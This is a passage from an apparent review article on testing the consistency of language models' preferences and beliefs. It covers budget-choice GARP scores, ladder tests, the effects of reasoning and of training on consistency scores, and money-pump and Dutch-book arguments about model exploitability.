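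Even the best models sometimes picked the same letter when the order of the outcomes was swapped. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50-50 split. The utilities fit better after averaging, which supports their reading. But in these cases, someone who asks only once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

A cycle rate below 1 percent is also less demanding than it sounds, because most sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. One item on the list is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and another is a gift of 10 dollars. Suppose the utilities of the outcomes lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a chooser ranks any two correctly unless they are less than $d$ apart, in which case it tosses a coin. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if the middle one is within $d$ of both others, and then they do so a quarter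 of the time:

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \left[ 1 - 2(1-d)^3 + (1-2d)^3 \right]$$

At $d = 0.08$, the cycle rate is 0.9 percent, even though the chooser picks at random for 15 percent of all pairs. A model with a low cycle rate therefore has a stable overall ranking, but it could still be inconsistent about outcomes of similar value.

### A test with similar outcomes

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested such outcomes directly. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 change one property of each to write three worse and three better variants, giving ladders with seven rungs. They kept 100 ladders after human reviewers and GPT-5.5 checked them. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, running each comparison 20 times at temperature 0, with half the runs in each order.

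A model that prefers the better rungs of a ladder should choose them over an outside statement at least as often as it chooses the worse ones. Ajavi and colleagues pass a ladder against a given statement only if the model's seven win rates never fall from one rung to the next better one. Models passed 59.5 percent of these tests on average, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 percent across 16 model configurations. The models did understand the ladders, since they picked the better rung 97.3 percent of the time when choosing between two from the same ladder.

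The pass rate makes dips seem more common than they are, because a single dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean a dip at about 8 percent of steps. The lowest score, 10.1 percent for GLM-4.5 Base, is probably also due to how it was measured. Ajavi and colleagues scored this model by its token probabilities, so its win rates could take any value and even a tiny dip would count as a failure. Its win rates fit a monotone curve as closely as those of the top scorers do.

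The test also has a weakness like the one GARP has with even splits. A model that prefers the outside statement to every rung has a flat curve, which passes. Sometimes that is the right answer, because a good enough statement should beat all seven rungs, but a model that ignored the rungs would also pass. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its average curves were notably flat. It also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it.

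Ajavi and colleagues found lower pass rates for religion (one ladder) and personal freedom (three ladders) than for life and species (four ladders). They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts. With so few ladders in each category, a couple of poorly graded ones could have produced the difference.

### Whether the two findings conflict

These measurements are compatible. A model could fit the random utility model exactly and still fail on a ladder. Suppose one rung has a mean utility of 1 and no variance, the next rung up has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1, and the outside statement has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model chooses the lower rung over the statement with probability $\Phi(1) = 0.84$, but the higher rung with probability $\Phi(1.2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.80$, even though it prefers the higher rung to the lower one 58 percent of the time in a direct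 comparison.

This explains only small dips. Ajavi and colleagues report that the models' win rates were usually near 0 or 1. If a win rate drops from near 1 to near 0 on a better rung, the model prefers the better rung to the worse one, the worse one to the statement, and the statement to the better rung. No utility function can explain this cycle.

The two papers disagree about scale. In the ladder test, GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ministral-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, passed 58.2 percent of the time without reasoning, compared with 58.6 percent for the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. However, *Utility Engineering* also covered much weaker models, including some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and others from the older Llama 2 family. Both results could hold if consistency improves with ability up to some point and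 then levels off. Ajavi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. Running both tests on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

### Letting a model reason first

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ajavi and colleagues tested six models with and without this reasoning. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed and the percentage with a statistically significant trend across the rungs.

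| Model | Passed, off | Passed, on | Trend, off | Trend, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five models, with large gains only in the GPT-5.4 family, and lowered it in GLM-4.5. But the share of curves with a clear trend fell in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from flat curves. A model that reasons may settle more firmly for or against the outside statement and then give the same answer on every rung. Counting only the curves that change at some point would show how much of the gain remains.

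*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models of different families and sizes complied more often with the four axioms of expected utility theory when they reasoned first. Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity requires that, if $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$, some lottery between $x$ and $z$ is exactly as good as $y$. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. A chooser who satisfies all four acts as if maximizing expected utility, which is a stricter standard than GARP.

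One reason may be that reasoning lets a model calculate expected values. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble almost entirely by expected value, and its choices switched sharply where the sure amount equaled the gamble's expected value. Always choosing the option with the higher expected value satisfies all four axioms. The same rule would score 1 in a budget test with two equally likely assets, but it doesn't determine how to divide money with a stranger or choose between meat and tomatoes. Budget tests using those choices would better show whether reasoning makes preferences more stable. The budget tests of reasoning models described earlier, Wen's on o1-mini and the LIRIS project's on DeepSeek-R1, have numerical problems that make them unusable for this.

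The written reasoning also doesn't always lead to the answer. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B has to choose between 20 and 30 dollars. It reasons that an AI can't receive money, settles on "Indifferent", and then answers with the 30 dollars. The Qwen3 reasoning models also complied modestly less with the axioms when Tak and colleagues told them to act out an emotion or altered their internal activations to induce one, and compliance fell further as the emotion's strength increased.

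### Training on the score itself

A developer could also train a model to be consistent. Under the penalty of $1 - \text{CCEI}$ that Andrews suggests, a program would generate budgets, score the model's choices and adjust the model to lower the penalty. Take the chooser who bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (45, 10) at prices (2, 1), for a CCEI of 0.80. If it puts $k$ points on good A in the first round, that bundle would cost $50 + 1.5k$ points in the second round. For $k$ between 10 and 33⅓, the penalty is

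$$1 - \text{CCEI} = 1 - \frac{50 + 1.5k}{100}$$

Training would raise $k$ from 20 towards 33⅓, where the penalty reaches zero. Small changes to the second purchase don't affect the penalty, so the model learns nothing from that round. With 25 budgets, the worst cycle alone determines the penalty, so the model would learn nothing from most rounds.

The endpoint is also a problem because it is an exact tie and GARP still fails there. Drawing new random prices for each batch would stop a model from settling on such a point. Andrews notes that money pump indices are positive whenever GARP fails, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes them awkward to train on. A more basic problem with every consistency index is that a model can bring the penalty to zero by always splitting the points evenly. A developer would need some other training signal to keep the model from learning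 to ignore prices.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, also object that the penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. They cite evidence from Nitsch and colleagues (2022) that the CCEI is highly sensitive to how researchers measure it. They propose training on examples of consistent choice instead.

They tried this with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series and is not a language model. They first created 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 rounds of choices among three goods. In every round, a program drew random bundles on the budget until one caused no GARP violation with the earlier rounds. After training on these histories, Chronos-2 predicted the choices of 154 real people from an experiment published in 2014. They gave it 35 rounds from each person, and it forecast up to 15 more at known prices.

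The extra training reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles by 31 percent for the next round and by 17 to 18 percent over 5, 10 or 15 rounds. Forecasts improved even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP and the mean CCEI of the whole group was 0.870. Over 10 rounds, forecasts improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. More consistent people were easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.456 between CCEI and forecast accuracy.

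It is less clear that GARP was responsible. Chronos-2 also learned from the artificial histories that spending always adds up to 100, so a higher price buys less for the same money. Aguiar and Kashaev compare the trained model with the original one and with random guesses, but not with a version trained on random choosers who spend the same budget. That comparison would show how much training on consistent choices adds beyond learning the budget rule. The experiment also measures only how well Chronos-2 predicts people's choices, so it provides no evidence that such training would make a model's own choices more consistent.

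### What a trained score is worth as evidence

A high score is evidence about untested behaviour only if a model that was inconsistent elsewhere would probably have scored lower. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model is equally likely to be consistent in general or only in a few settings. A generally consistent model gets a high score 90 percent of the time, and a narrowly consistent one 20 percent. A high score then raises the probability of general consistency from 50 to 82 percent. If the developer trains on the test until either kind of model would get a high score 99 percent of the time, a high score leaves the probability at 50 percent. The training may have made the model more consistent everywhere, but its score on the trained tasks can't show whether it did.

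Improvements in consistency are more informative when nobody trained the model to be consistent. Andrews cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced the contradictions between its forecasts.

If a model has been trained to be consistent, an evaluator can recover some of the lost evidence by testing it in domains the developer kept out of training. The developer could hold back one of the training contexts Andrews proposes, such as the use of time, but it has to differ enough from the others. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of outcomes rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But the new pairs came from the same 373 outcomes as the training pairs, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average.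 On open-ended questions, which were less like the training questions, the share of answers with the highest utility fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent.

For budget choices, the developer could train the model with two goods and reserve choices among three or more for testing. Training with two goods can't penalize cycles that need three, such as those of a chooser who always buys the good with the middle price, so a high score on the reserved choices would be evidence of something the model didn't learn directly from the penalty. The wording and answer format could also differ between training and testing. The developer must not use the reserved scores to choose between versions of the model, because that would gradually turn the test into another training target. The evaluator should also test the model before the consistency training, since a reserved score of 0.99 afterward shows no benefit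 from the training if the model already scored 0.99.

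## Whether budget scores predict consistency in other choices

If a budget score measures a general trait, models that score high should also be consistent when they choose between gambles or answer moral questions. In people, the score seems to reflect something that matters outside the test, though it is only weakly related to other measures of how well they make decisions. There is much less evidence for language models.

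### Consistency and wealth in Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 25 budgets with two risky assets to 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel. The participants' average CCEI was 0.881.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, leaving out pensions. They used the score of whoever was most involved in the household's finances. In 517 households, the fitted relationship was

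$$\log(\text{wealth}) = 1.35 \times \text{CCEI} + \text{terms for other characteristics}$$

A score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13, based on these figures) was associated with 18 percent more wealth. In other versions of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 15 to 19 percent, as Choi and colleagues reported in the *American Economic Review* in 2014.

The other terms cover income, age, sex, education, occupation, partner and children. Consistent people might also have earned more in the past, or be more cautious or conscientious, but the link barely shrank when Choi and colleagues added measures of these things. For example, when they included household income from two earlier years, the coefficient fell from 1.93 to 1.89 in the 449 households that had the data.

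However, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from about 3 to 33 percent more wealth per standard deviation. The main analysis also leaves out households with negative wealth, and a version in euros that includes them is not quite significant at the 5 percent level. Causation could also run the other way, since managing more money may make people better at dividing it. None of the added controls rules that out.

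The score's relationship to other tests is more relevant to language models. Of the people in this experiment, 624 had also taken part in a lottery experiment that estimated how often each person chose at random. The CCEI had a correlation of 0.178 with consistency in that experiment, and 0.193 with a three-question test of whether people check their first intuition. Each measure therefore accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the CCEI. Noise in short tests lowers such correlations, so the underlying traits may be more closely related. But even in people, a budget score is a poor guide to how someone will do on another test of consistency.

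Choi and colleagues also tried a stricter score. For each choice they added its mirror image, with the prices and the quantities swapped, and calculated the CCEI of all 50 choices. Because the two assets are equally likely to pay, a sensible chooser should be willing to make the mirrored choice too. Someone who spends 100 points on A at prices (2, 1) buys (50, 0), and the mirror image is (0, 50) at prices (1, 2). Together these two choices have a CCEI of 0.50, although always choosing A scores 1 on the ordinary test. The average fell from 0.881 on the ordinary score to 0.733 on the stricter one. The stricter score didn't help predict wealth once the ordinary score was included, but it would be easy to add to tests of language models because it needs no new choices.

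### What might carry over to a language model

People's low scores probably come partly from carelessness or trouble with numbers, which would also affect their other decisions. A model's score may have a narrower cause. GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores roughly fit a rule for two numbers, and they fell sharply when the same prices were stated the other way round. Choi and colleagues note that people can satisfy GARP by adopting a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, and that their choices may then not reveal their true preferences.

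None of the budget tests described so far compares a language model's CCEI with how well it does at anything else. The closest result is about beliefs and comes from work by Paleka and colleagues (2025), which Andrews cites. They checked whether models' forecasts of logically related events were consistent with each other, and found that more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

Part of that link is arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance of rain and a 50 percent chance of no rain. Changing these to 60 and 40 percent lowers the total squared error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. A correction like this exists for any incoherent set of forecasts, and finding it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Budget choices have no outcome that could make them right or wrong, so the result for forecasts gives little reason to expect a similar link for the CCEI.

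### Moral questions with prices

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the CCEI to survey answers. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In the first round the models could give any answers. In each of the next 160, their answers had to meet a limit such as

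$$2q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 + q_5 = 12$$

where $q_1$ is the answer to the first statement. One more point of agreement with that statement uses up as much of the limit as two points on any other, so the coefficients work as prices.

With ordinary goods, more is better, but a model may prefer an answer of 2 to an answer of 5. Seror handles this by measuring the answers from different starting points. If the starting point for the first statement is 5, the first term becomes $2(5 - q_1)$, and moving down from full agreement uses up the budget. He chose the starting points so that the model's unrestricted answers always exceeded the budget, and it could get closer to its unrestricted answer on one statement only by moving further from it on another.

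Models often made arithmetic errors when they had to meet the limit themselves, so Seror let them pick from 100 sets of answers drawn at random from those that met it. For each model, he also simulated 1,000 choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven models scored higher than at least 95 percent of their random choosers: Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5-110B, Mixtral 8x22B, and one version each of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4. Their CCEIs were only 0.333 to 0.417. (The paper's formula would make 0 the perfect score, but its test and discussion treat higher scores as more consistent.)

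If all 39 models chose at random, about two would pass, so seven passes suggest that some of the models chose with some consistency. It is harder to tell which ones, because even the best model would fail after a standard correction for 39 comparisons. The correction would require that no more than about 0.1 percent of random choosers score higher than the model, and 0.6 percent did.

Three of the models, or close versions of them, have also taken the ordinary budget test.

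| Model | CCEI, two risky assets | CCEI, self and stranger | CCEI, moral survey | Random choosers above the moral score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.333 | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 (three entries in the survey) | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.267 to 0.294 | 38 to 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.250 | 83% |

A near-perfect budget score doesn't guarantee that a model will beat random choice on the moral survey. The three models rank in the same order on risky assets and moral answers, which might hint at a common trait, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The rankings also no longer match if we replace the risky-asset scores with those for sharing money with a stranger.

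The moral scores may reflect the lists more than the models' values. GPT-3.5 had trouble with a list of 11 bundles, and these lists had 100 entries. One Mistral model called its answer "just a random selection", and several models chose the first option throughout the restricted rounds. Seror treats the scores as lower bounds because a model's preferred answers may be missing from a list. Simulating a chooser that has fixed moral views and picks the best available option from the same lists would show how high a score is possible.

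Seror also estimated the ideal answers of the seven models that passed. They all lie between 2.20 and 3.06, which he interprets as a mostly neutral moral stance. But the starting points are spread over the whole scale, so a model that picked mostly at random would probably also have estimated ideals near the middle. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five statements in the first round, yet its estimated ideals are between 2.2 and 2.8. It may have been censoring itself in the first round, as Seror suggests, or its later answers may have been mostly noise.

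### Cycles among gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were chat or instruct versions, which were trained further to respond to users. The models chose between two gambles at a time, such as a 7 in 24 chance of 5 dollars and an 8 in 24 chance of 4.75 dollars. The gambles came from five sets of five. Each model saw every pair within a set in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices across all ten models.

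Because the answers vary, Song and colleagues used two probabilistic versions of transitivity. The first requires that if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. The second assumes that the model draws a complete ranking at random before each choice. This implies, for any three gambles,

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. Under the second version, at least 80 percent of its rankings must then put A above B above C, so it must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, it passes the first version but fails the second.

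Out of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 were in chat or instruct versions of the models, including seven in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 used the same format, with percentages and dollar signs. Song and colleagues hypothesize that the additional training made the models' answers more variable.

Another possible explanation is that the base models often answered by position or at random, which would have given them little chance to contradict themselves, whereas a chat version with clearer preferences would have had more. The results combine the two orders of each pair, which, as in *Utility Engineering*, turns a habit of always giving the same answer into a 50-50 split. The left side of the inequality would then be 0.5, well below 1, so a model with this habit would produce strong evidence for the random-ranking version without comparing any gambles.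 The share of pairs in which a model picked the same gamble in both orders would help to decide between these explanations.

Neither budget experiment used these Llama models, so the results can't be compared directly with budget scores. The closest match is Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded the model with seven violations and had the lowest budget scores of the four later models.

### Two measures of the same values

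A researcher who wants to correlate budget scores with another test also has to decide how the other test should record answers, and this decision can determine the result. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked which of two values mattered more. For the revealed ranking, they asked the model to choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. (These are still answers to hypothetical questions, as most budget choices by models are.)

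When models had to pick one side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. It rose to about 0.7 when models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the first task. When models could give those answers in both tasks, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them.

Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings. In the first task, this removes weak preferences that a forced choice would have recorded as real ones, so the remaining answers predict the dilemmas better. But it can also leave too little data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and if a model gives neutral answers to 90 percent of them, only 12 pairs remain for ranking all 16 values. The low correlations in the last version may therefore come from sparse data, and they don't show that the models' values changed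 between tasks.

They also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before it faced the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the two rankings closer together, and for the Claude models it moved them further apart. A model can evidently be given an explicit ranking and still make choices that don't follow it.

The same kind of mismatch can arise for beliefs, the subject of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance of rain but won't pay 4 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains. It might just dislike risk. A better test offers the model a choice between that ticket and one that pays 10 dollars if a coin lands heads. If it chooses the coin ticket, its choice doesn't fit its stated probability, whatever its attitude to risk. A budget score wouldn't detect this, because GARP doesn't take the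 odds into account.

### A study that would measure the correlation

The results of these tests are on different scales. Random choosers average about 0.72 on GPT-3.5's budgets but around 0.3 on the moral survey, and the studies of gambles and stated values don't use the CCEI. This makes levels hard to compare, but we could still calculate correlations across models if the same models took every test, and so far few have. *Utility Engineering* and *Sparks of Rationality* use other measures of consistency, but neither includes budget choices.

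The first requirement is a budget test that strong models don't all pass. Suppose the true correlation between budget consistency and another test is $r$, but the models in the study have only a fraction $k$ of the full spread in budget scores. The study will then find a correlation of about

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 k^2}}$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $k = 0.1$, the correlation is only 0.06. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 2,400 to detect one of 0.06. Harder tests, with more goods or several wordings, should spread the scores out.

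The models should also come from many developers. Seven sizes of Qwen2.5 share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated models. Each model should take every test twice, with new questions the second time, so that researchers can tell a weak relationship from a noisy measurement. The other tests could include pairs of gambles, moral dilemmas and forecasts. They could also include at least one task whose outcome doesn't depend on consistency by definition, such as the return on a simulated investment.

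General ability is the most likely source of a misleading result, because capable models tend to do better on everything. If $x$ is the budget score, $y$ the other test and $z$ a measure of ability, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ with ability held fixed is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz} r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.7 with ability, the correlation between them after controlling for ability is only 0.02. The budget score would then predict the other test, but it would add almost nothing to the prediction from an ordinary capability benchmark. These correlations should be checked under more than one answer format, because the format can affect the result. Across 16 models, Mahajan and colleagues found that agreement between stated and revealed values rose with capability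 (a correlation of 0.58) when only the stated task allowed neutral answers, but found no significant relationship in the other two versions.

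## Whether high scores show that a model cannot be exploited

Philosophers often defend consistent preferences by arguing that inconsistent ones can be exploited. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can use a *money pump*, a series of swaps that each look like an improvement but together leave that person with less than before. If choices satisfy GARP, no money pump can be built from those choices alone. A score just below 1 doesn't rule one out, and no score covers offers that weren't in the test.

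### From a GARP violation to a loss

Consider again the chooser who bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (45, 10) at prices (2, 1), and suppose it now holds (55, 20). At prices (1, 2), it spent 100 points on (20, 40) when (55, 20) would have cost 95, so it should accept a trade of (55, 20) for (20, 40). At prices (2, 1), it spent 100 points on (45, 10) when (20, 40) would have cost 80, so it should then accept a trade of (20, 40) for (45, 10). After both trades, it has 10 fewer units of each good than it started with.

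This can't happen to a chooser who follows one utility function throughout. Each swap it accepts gives it at least as much utility as before, and utility rises with quantity, so it can never end up with less of everything.

The pump and the money pump index both assume that the trader knows the chooser's choices, that the chooser's preferences persist from one offer to the next, and that the chooser accepts every trade its earlier choices favour. The first two assumptions are more realistic for a language model than for a person, because a trader with access to the same model can question it thousands of times beforehand, and the model has no memory of its last loss in a fresh conversation. The third is less certain, because a budget test measures only how the model divides points between goods, which is a different task from accepting or refusing a swap.

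A score close to 1 doesn't guarantee a small loss. Suppose a chooser spends 100 points on (33.2, 33.4) at prices (1, 2) and another 100 on (50, 0) at prices (2, 1). The first bundle would have cost 99.8 points in the second round, and the second would have cost 50 in the first, so each is revealed preferred to the other. The CCEI is 0.998, the same as GPT-3.5's average for risky assets. If this chooser holds (65, 15), which costs 95 at prices (1, 2), it should swap it for (33.2, 33.4) and then swap that for (50, 0), losing 15 units of each good. The CCEI is high because the preference for (50, 0) over (33.2, 33.4) is revealed by only 0.2 points, and the pump fails if the chooser doesn't act on so small a difference. To judge whether a model can be exploited, it is therefore more useful to know how many runs satisfy GARP than to know the average CCEI.

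Some economists use the term "money pump" more broadly, so that even choices satisfying GARP can admit one. Suppose a chooser buys (40, 30) at prices (1, 2) and then (45, 10) at prices (2, 1), spending 100 each time. The first bundle would have cost 110 in the second round, so the choices don't violate GARP. An arbitrageur who can trade at both sets of prices still profits. It buys (45, 10) at the first prices for 65 and sells it to the chooser for 100, then buys (40, 30) at the second prices for 110 and sells it for 100, gaining 25 overall. As *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) explains, such profits are impossible only if there is a single well-behaved utility function $U$ for which every chosen bundle maximizes utility minus cost, $U(x) - p_t \cdot x$, which is a stricter condition than GARP. But this arbitrageur profits by buying each bundle at prices the chooser didn't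 face when choosing it, much as a shopkeeper does, and the chooser hasn't traded in a circle.

### Foresight and resolve

A chooser might avoid a pump by looking ahead. The chooser who always spends everything on the good with the middle price ranks, by its choices, 50 units of A above 50 of B, 50 of B above 50 of C, and 50 of C above 50 of A. It also ranks 49 of A above 50 of B, because with 98 points to spend it would buy 49 of A when 50 of B would have cost only 50 points. If it holds 50 of A, a trader can offer 50 of C in exchange, then 50 of B for the C, then 49 of A for the B. A chooser who judges each offer alone, without looking ahead, accepts all three and loses a unit of A.

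With foresight, it would refuse the second offer. If it took the 50 of B, it would then accept 49 of A, so the second offer is a choice between 49 of A and the 50 of C it already has. It prefers the 50 of C, so it would keep that and lose nothing.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight blocks this version. His reply is a pump that works even if the chooser knows the whole sequence in advance, because the trader asks for payment first:

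| Offer | If the chooser accepts | If it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Ends with 49 of A | Gets the second offer |
| Second | Ends with 50 of B | Gets the third offer |
| Third | Ends with 50 of C | Keeps 50 of A |

The chooser would accept the third offer, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is then a choice between 49 of A and 50 of B, and it takes the 49 of A. It ends up with one unit less than the 50 it could have kept by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the payment exceeds a million dollars.

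A *resolute* chooser would decide at the start to refuse everything and stick to that plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all. If the chooser still prefers C when the third offer comes, refusing it means acting against its preference at that moment, which he considers irrational. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it has given up its cyclic preferences, and the argument against them has succeeded. The chooser might instead refuse because it cares about not being pumped, but Gustafsson replies that once it has passed up the chance to keep something for free, that chance is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what it does next.

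These replies defend a claim about rationality. (The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* denies that such arguments amount to a theorem, but that is a separate dispute.) Gustafsson isn't trying to show that money pumps make money, so evidence that people don't let traders pump them continuously doesn't trouble him. Someone who puts a language model in charge of a budget cares more about whether it will lose money than whether it is rational. A model that obeys an instruction to refuse all swaps may be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but it loses nothing to this trader.

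### A pump made from two wordings

A trader who controls how an offer is worded can create a cycle even if the model is perfectly consistent within each wording. Imagine a model that maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two quantities under wording 1, and the smaller of the two quantities under wording 2. It would score 1 in either. Suppose it holds (33, 33):

| Wording | Gives up | Gets | Value of old bundle | Value of new bundle |
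| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (33, 33) | (60, 16) | 11.49 | 11.75 |
| 2 | (60, 16) | (30, 30) | 16 | 30 |

After two swaps, the model has lost 3 units of each good. The trader can repeat the cycle in the same proportions, and after ten rounds the model would have about 12.7 units of each left. The trader could instead take 32 of the 33 units of each good in a single round by offering (133, 0) under wording 1 and (1, 1) under wording 2.

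This example is hypothetical, and nobody has observed a model making these trades. It also assumes that the model would judge a swap by the same utility function that fits its budget choices, but this assumption is unnecessary if the trader presents both steps as budgets. Suppose the model holds (40, 40), and the trader exchanges this bundle for 120 points, its value at prices (1, 2). Under wording 1, the model spends the points on (80, 20). The trader then exchanges that bundle for 140 points, its value at prices (1, 3), and switches to wording 2. The model now buys equal quantities, (35, 35), which leaves it with 5 fewer of each good than it started with.

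GPT-3.5 may have roughly followed the first of these rules when its prompts stated returns and the second when they stated prices. A developer could block this kind of money pump by having a program convert every offer to one fixed format before the model sees it.

### Dutch books against models' forecasts

The most detailed direct test of exploitability concerns beliefs rather than preferences. A trader can exploit a model's inconsistent beliefs with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair by the model's stated probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models to forecast stock returns for 100 stock-date pairs. They gave each model the previous 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability of each of the 14 events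 that these ranges can form, such as "below −1 standard deviation" or "not between 0 and 1".

They measured inconsistency by the largest profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. Total stakes must be limited, because otherwise an arbitrageur could make any guaranteed profit arbitrarily large by scaling up every bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also looks for Dutch books against language models, sets no such limit and treats the result as a yes-or-no diagnostic.

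In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833. An arbitrageur who bet a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one would earn 0.011 whatever the stock did.

The average profit per 100 dollars of stakes ranged from 21 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to almost 20 dollars for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most half a cent. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91). In further tests of GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks in the prompt could make it much less consistent. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had a significant effect.

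Nobody bet on the forecasts, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that they weren't tradable and that the "profits" only measure inconsistency. They also note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly consistent. Like a chooser who always splits the points evenly, this forecaster cannot fail the test and doesn't need to look at the data.

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observe, according to Andrews, that a trader could exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books and their intransitive preferences with money pumps. Andrews mentions no completed trades and gives no figures for the losses, so his account supports the claim that a trader could construct such exploits, but not an estimate of what they would earn.

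### Goldstein's argument that every language model is exploitable

If exploitability followed from how language models work, no score could rule it out. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that it does. His central point is that picking the most likely answer to a question about preferences is a different task from picking the best option. Suppose a model's token probabilities reflect uncertainty over how to rank three actions:

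| Ranking, best first | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that place A above B have a total probability of 0.6, so at temperature 0 the model chooses A over B. For the same reason, it chooses B over C and C over A. These choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, just as majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent.

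Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three views of their probabilities is right:

| View | Probability of the view | A | B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

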